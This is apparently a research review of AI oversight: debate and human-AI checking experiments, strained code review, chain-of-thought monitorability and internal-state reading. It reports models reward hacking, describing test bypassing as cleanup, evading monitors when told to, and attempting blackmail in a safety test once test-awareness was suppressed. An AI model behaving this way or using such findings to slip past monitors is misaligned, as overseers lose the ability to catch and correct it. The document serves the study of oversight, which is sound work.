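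They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With evenly matched players and a slope of 1, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed about 6% of the time (24% × 24%). If the game favours the Guard by 300 points, one step succeeds 36% of the time, two steps 41% and three steps 38%. Extra steps therefore help only in games that favour the overseer, and too many lower the success rate again.

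At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for the other three games. The debate judge did barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. A random player in the other games almost never wins, so most of debate's lead comes from being easier to win by guessing.

All of these estimates are extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points and no pair was 400 points apart. The Houdinis were also ordinary models following a prompt, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to catch. The calculation doesn't show where people would fall on the scale, since Chatbot Arena rates models and not the people who vote on them.

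### Human judges and a persuasive adviser

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, non-specialists using an unreliable AI assistant beat both the assistant alone and their own unaided answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found, less encouragingly, that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest.

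With this strategy, the pair can score higher than either the person or the assistant would alone, even if nobody notices any of the assistant's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the assistant is right on 70% of every kind of question. Together they get 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 right. If a better assistant is right 95% of the time, the pair gets 96.5 right. The person adds 9 correct answers to the first assistant's score but only 1.5 to the second's, and will add none once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

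The early debate experiments also had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But such a judge has less information than the debaters, not necessarily less ability, and a debater can supply the missing information by quoting the text. In a 2024 study without hidden texts, model judges that were given a debate didn't consistently do better than those that answered directly.

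Most of these studies compare debate to advice from a single adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A more capable adviser can make the judge less accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right, and the judges' accuracy fell.

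Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments under conditions closer to normal use. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and let the AI give its real answer. In one experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed hard two-option questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In the other experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4. The guidance gave no overall advantage either, and people with and without it became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

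Two newer studies with human judges found larger benefits from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. By design, about half of the judges in each experiment started with a false belief.

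| Judges and task | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Non-experts, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Non-experts, science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-percentage-point gain in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still low. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%. The reported percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 judges, or about 58%, with a margin of error of about ten points in either direction. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but we can't be sure that it made judges more accurate than guessing.

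Several judges together did better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate also seems to have a better effect on confidence than a single adviser does. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, while debate reduced overconfidence among sceptics. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall after a debate, and 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. That makes confidence a useful signal, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident, and about a quarter of those were wrong.

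Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. These models started with more correct answers than the human judges, who had been given false beliefs, so their accuracy had further to fall. When the researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold false beliefs, two of the five larger models improved significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak model judges in a different setting, where the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument and decides whether training should reward the answer. The benefit of debate therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task as well as on the capability gap.

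### Combining human and AI ratings

People can also help by checking only the cases where an AI is likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and 475 people recruited online did the same without its help. To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers sampled its rating of each sentence up to 50 times and calculated the share of samples that agreed.

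Overall, the AI was more accurate than people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest.

| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
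| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Here the combination of human and AI was more accurate than either alone, which is unusual when the AI is the stronger of the two. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, which both Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people working with an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI by itself.

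In ten further experiments with about 72 people each, Jain and colleagues found that the effect of AI help depended heavily on what the AI showed people. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI also showed its reasoning and verdict, people did even better on the sentences it had got right but significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A debate format neither helped nor harmed accuracy, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other format and people ignored it.

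These benefits didn't last. After more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because people from the earlier experiments could take part in the one that produced it. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflated that result slightly.

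A more basic limit is that people can correct only the mistakes they are shown. The AI rated about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrongly, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people rated. The other 125 mistakes, more than half, were in sentences where the AI was fairly confident. If a stronger AI makes fewer mistakes but is confident about most of them, people will see an even smaller share.

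### The gaps that nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests how well people judge open-ended work by a system far more capable than they are. The participants chose between two statements or checked single sentences, which is very different from judging a month-long research project or a company's strategy. Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about mirror life than the average participant, but a specialist could have corrected it.

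Researchers keep the experiments within this range because they need to know the right answers to score the checkers. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as AI approaches the level of the experts who supply them.

Researchers could get around part of this by hiding known flaws in long pieces of AI work, asking people of different abilities to find them, and repeating the test with work from stronger systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability, and the means to intervene. Planting flaws would let researchers vary detectability and ability separately. They could also ask reviewers to predict how a change to the work would affect the result, which would measure understanding separately from checking. But a strong system's natural mistakes may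 be subtler than anything a researcher thinks to plant, so success at finding planted flaws would be weaker evidence than failure.

### When reviewers run out of time

Outside the laboratory, checking can fail even when reviewers are able to do it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how much oversight an organisation needs, how much it has the capacity for, and how much it achieves. Faster AI raises the need by producing more work to review. An organisation may also achieve less oversight than it has the capacity for because it skips reviews to save time or money.

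*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active for at least three months, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

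The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many as before without comment. We would expect this if people had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and the work kept arriving. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others. Reviewers who did read the AI's code apparently still found things to comment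 on.

This suggests that reviewers ran short of time before the code became too hard for them to understand, though the study didn't test their understanding. Some silent approvals may have come from people who couldn't follow the code or who had come to trust the AI. The company also deliberately moved some reviews to AI, so not all of the decline reflects overloaded reviewers.

The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. But these measures miss security holes, code that becomes hard to maintain, and faults nobody has noticed yet, so He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

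Human review is also limited elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code showed traces of AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code had these AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas the opposite was true of code that people wrote without AI.

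The burden grows further if each piece of work also gets longer. Suppose an AI system produces 50 pieces of work a day, each of which would take a person eight hours, and a reviewer can check a piece in a tenth of that time. Checking takes 50 × 0.8 = 40 hours a day, or five reviewers working eight hours each. After three doublings of length, each piece represents 64 hours of human work and takes 6.4 hours to check. Checking then takes 320 hours a day, or 40 reviewers, even though the reviewers can judge any given page as well as before. If the work lengthened as fast as METR's time horizons, at the reported 3.6 months per doubling, the three doublings would take about 11 months.

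A company that keeps five reviewers could check one piece in eight. This would show roughly how often the system fails, and engineers could use that to improve it, but seven out of eight faulty pieces would go out unchecked. Alternatively, an AI could review everything and send people only the cases it was unsure about. If that were 15% of the work, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, six reviewers would be enough. But those reviewers would never see the mistakes the AI reviewer was confident about, which were more than half of all mistakes in that experiment.

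To check everything with five people, the company would need to cut checking time from 10% of the human working time to 1.25%, or 48 minutes for a 64-hour project.

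## Judging whether people can follow a system's reasoning

A reviewer who can follow how a system reached its result may be able to find mistakes without redoing the work. Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

When people say that humans can no longer understand AI, they could mean that nobody can read a system's written reasoning, that the reasoning leaves out what really produced the answer, or that the idea behind the answer is too difficult for a person to learn. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others. For example, a chain of thought in perfect English may have little to do with how the model got its answer, and a network whose inner workings nobody can read may be using an idea that is easy to explain.

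### Why the reasoning is readable at all

One reason why reading a model's reasoning can reveal what it is doing, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), is that models have to write down intermediate results on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as written tokens. If, for example, one pass through the stack could do at most five steps that each depend on the one before, a problem with 50 such steps would need at least ten passes, with something written down between them.

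The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that exploited flaws in their training. This tendency is less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks.

Neither reason guarantees that people can read the text, since a model could give words its own meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default because models first learn language from human writing. But reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, and then nothing keeps the reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models trained this way drifted away from legible English.

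People still seem able to follow current models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an excerpt in which GPT-5.5 starts on a physics question with "We need answer multiple choice" and continues in clipped notes that a patient reader can follow. The UK AI Security Institute could see from Astra's reasoning that the model had considered which targets were off limits before it attacked some of them in a simulation. But a few examples can't show how much of a model's reasoning people could follow.

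*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a capable language model to rate the legibility of a system's reasoning (whether a person could follow it) and its coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This takes little enough effort to repeat for every new model. But a language model may be able to follow text that people can't, so somebody would have to compare its ratings with those of human readers.

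### Scoring what the reasoning reveals

Readable text is useful for oversight only if it shows what the model is doing. To measure this property, monitorability, OpenAI gives a model a task and asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the known truth. There are three kinds of question:

- Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, affect the model's answer?
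- Which steps did the model take on a problem with only a few possible solutions?
- Does the model's work have a certain property, such as code that cheats a test?

The score, called g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. The square of the geometric mean of two rates is their product:

g-mean² = (share caught) × (share cleared)

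A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work. Tossing a coin would score 0.25.

OpenAI also varies what the monitor can see. When it compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the results depended on this:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
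|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at greater lengths |
| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. At the same "medium" effort setting, Astra writes much less than Sol, and it more often writes nothing or almost nothing. As an invented example, suppose two models both score 0.8 when they reason at length and 0.4 when they reason briefly. If one reasons at length 80% of the time and the other 40%, their average scores are 0.72 and 0.56, even though they are equally monitorable at either length.

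Length doesn't explain all the differences between Astra's reasoning and Sol's. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, even when Astra wrote as much as Sol. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter reasoning often described getting around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

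The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't directly measure how well people can follow Astra's reasoning. People would presumably have the same problem with missing text, but they might do better or worse with ambiguous wording.

### Whether capability or training causes the decline

More capable models may need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. It adds that, according to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, the time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

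This would lower monitorability on easy tasks first. If the longest task a model can do without writing out its reasoning grows from 2 minutes of human work to 20, the model no longer has to write anything for a 10-minute task but still does for a 10-hour one. Monitorability could therefore fall on a fixed set of tests even if the model's reasoning on its hardest work stayed as informative as before. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, but apparently not on tasks that required written reasoning.

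Capability can't be the only thing that affects monitorability, because the same model becomes easier to monitor when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning usually improves test results too, so within one model, better performance often comes with higher monitorability. Monitorability also depends on what the monitor can see, since Astra's actions and final answers revealed more than Sol's did.

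*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training affects monitorability. The researchers trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems with different limits on response length. Longer responses during training made the model less monitorable in most subjects. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI compared long and short reasoning from finished models, not models trained with different limits. The small model was also less monitorable on larger logic puzzles. The researchers suggest that when a problem is too hard for the model to solve reliably, it may use a hint without clearly saying so.

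Whether graders see the reasoning during training also matters. If they reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write text that they approve of but that reveals less about how it decides. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can happen even when graders see only the final answer. The same parts of the network help produce both the answer and the reasoning, so rewarding attractive answers may change the reasoning too.

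OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. But it reached this conclusion while investigating controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, and the increase was correlated with the ability to work without writing. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture didn't cause the increase. These findings don't explain why monitorability fell, although the fall could share a cause with the increase in controllability.

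Architecture could matter more in future. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can send information through the same layers several times before producing any output. Each loop adds reasoning steps that nobody can read. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

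To separate the effects of capability and training, we'd want to compare models with similar capability scores but different training. Astra and Sol differ in both, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A developer could train two copies of one model, let graders see the reasoning of only one, and then compare the copies at checkpoints where their capability scores match. The small-model experiment comes closest to this design, but its results may not apply to models the size of Astra.

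For now, capability is a plausible cause of reduced monitorability on tasks that models can learn to do without writing out their reasoning, and training choices clearly matter in at least one small model. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its current purpose within a year. One drop between two models from the same company is weak evidence for such a confident forecast, though the forecast may prove right. OpenAI says that similar declines in later models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

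### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers can also try to read a model's reasoning from inside the network, whether or not the model writes it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for this developed at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculated how small changes in this list affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 pieces of text. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer. They then used the model's own output matrix *W* to turn the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

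scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those the state would tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. The lens can therefore detect a concept the model is using even if the model never writes the word for it.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens before the model answered "8". To test whether the model used this concept or only represented it, they replaced the part of the state that represented "spider" with the part for "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "6".

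On 50 similar questions, swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number of legs, and is evidence against the objection that the "spider" part might already contain some of the answer "8".

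The lens covers only a small part of the state. About 25 of its word-directions are typically active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the reasoning the lens reveals. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the representation of each unspoken concept into a part readable through the lens and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part.

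A lot of processing also seems to bypass this readable part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active word-directions, the model lost almost all ability to answer two-step questions but could still classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. It also did much better on mathematics problems if it could write out the steps, which supports the idea that written reasoning can take over work from the internal state.

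The researchers used the lens to look for things Claude hadn't said. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its answer. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", so the model had apparently recognised the results as an attack.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. After these and related concepts were removed, the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's written reasoning had already revealed its suspicion in most runs, so the lens mainly added evidence of how that suspicion affected its behaviour.

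The method can name only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not show up in the lens. They worked mainly with Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how much the method would reveal about a newer model or one from another company. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the technique but doesn't test the larger claims.

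### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Even if people can't read a network directly, they may be able to learn what it has discovered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal state for directions associated with particular plans, which they treated as concepts. They kept the concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also tested whether each concept could help another AI system that didn't already have it. They then chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

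Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first attempted a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and the number of puzzles at each stage.

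| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one of the opening positions, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a safe square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it provoked a Black pawn to advance, then retreated it to the safe square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

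Solving new positions is better evidence of understanding than agreeing with an explanation, because the player has to recognise where the idea applies. But the experiment was very small. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so practice or a difference in difficulty between the tests could explain some of the gains. Learning also failed in some cases. One player found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. After the lesson, players sometimes mentioned the right move and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

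The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another AI system. They also looked only for concepts that a single direction in the network could represent, so they could have missed more complicated ones.

Chess is a favourable case for this kind of teaching. Players have studied it for centuries and share a precise vocabulary for positions and plans. The rules are exact, the whole position is visible, and strong programs can quickly confirm whether a move is good. The students were among the best players in the world and could work out a general idea from a few examples without a verbal explanation. Medicine rarely offers such quick confirmation, and an idea in a new field of science might require concepts people don't yet have words for.

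### Which systems the claim fits

There is good evidence that people can't follow everything inside a modern language model. The best current evidence comes from Claude's 4.5 models, whose internal state researchers could interpret only in part, even with full access. But AlphaZero was also hard to interpret, and it could only play board games. This opacity comes from how neural networks work, so a system can be opaque without scoring high on any general scale of capability.

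Some evidence suggests that written reasoning has become less informative. It comes mainly from OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially from cases where Astra wrote little, so it doesn't show that people can't read Astra's reasoning when it writes at length.

The claim that AI systems have ideas people can't learn has the least support. The chess study is modest evidence against it for AlphaZero. For language models, the closest evidence in its favor is that mathematicians found an OpenAI model's Navier–Stokes paper virtually unreadable, but that could be due to the writing rather than the ideas. Researchers could test this by having the model teach mathematicians its method through worked examples, then asking them to use it on new problems.
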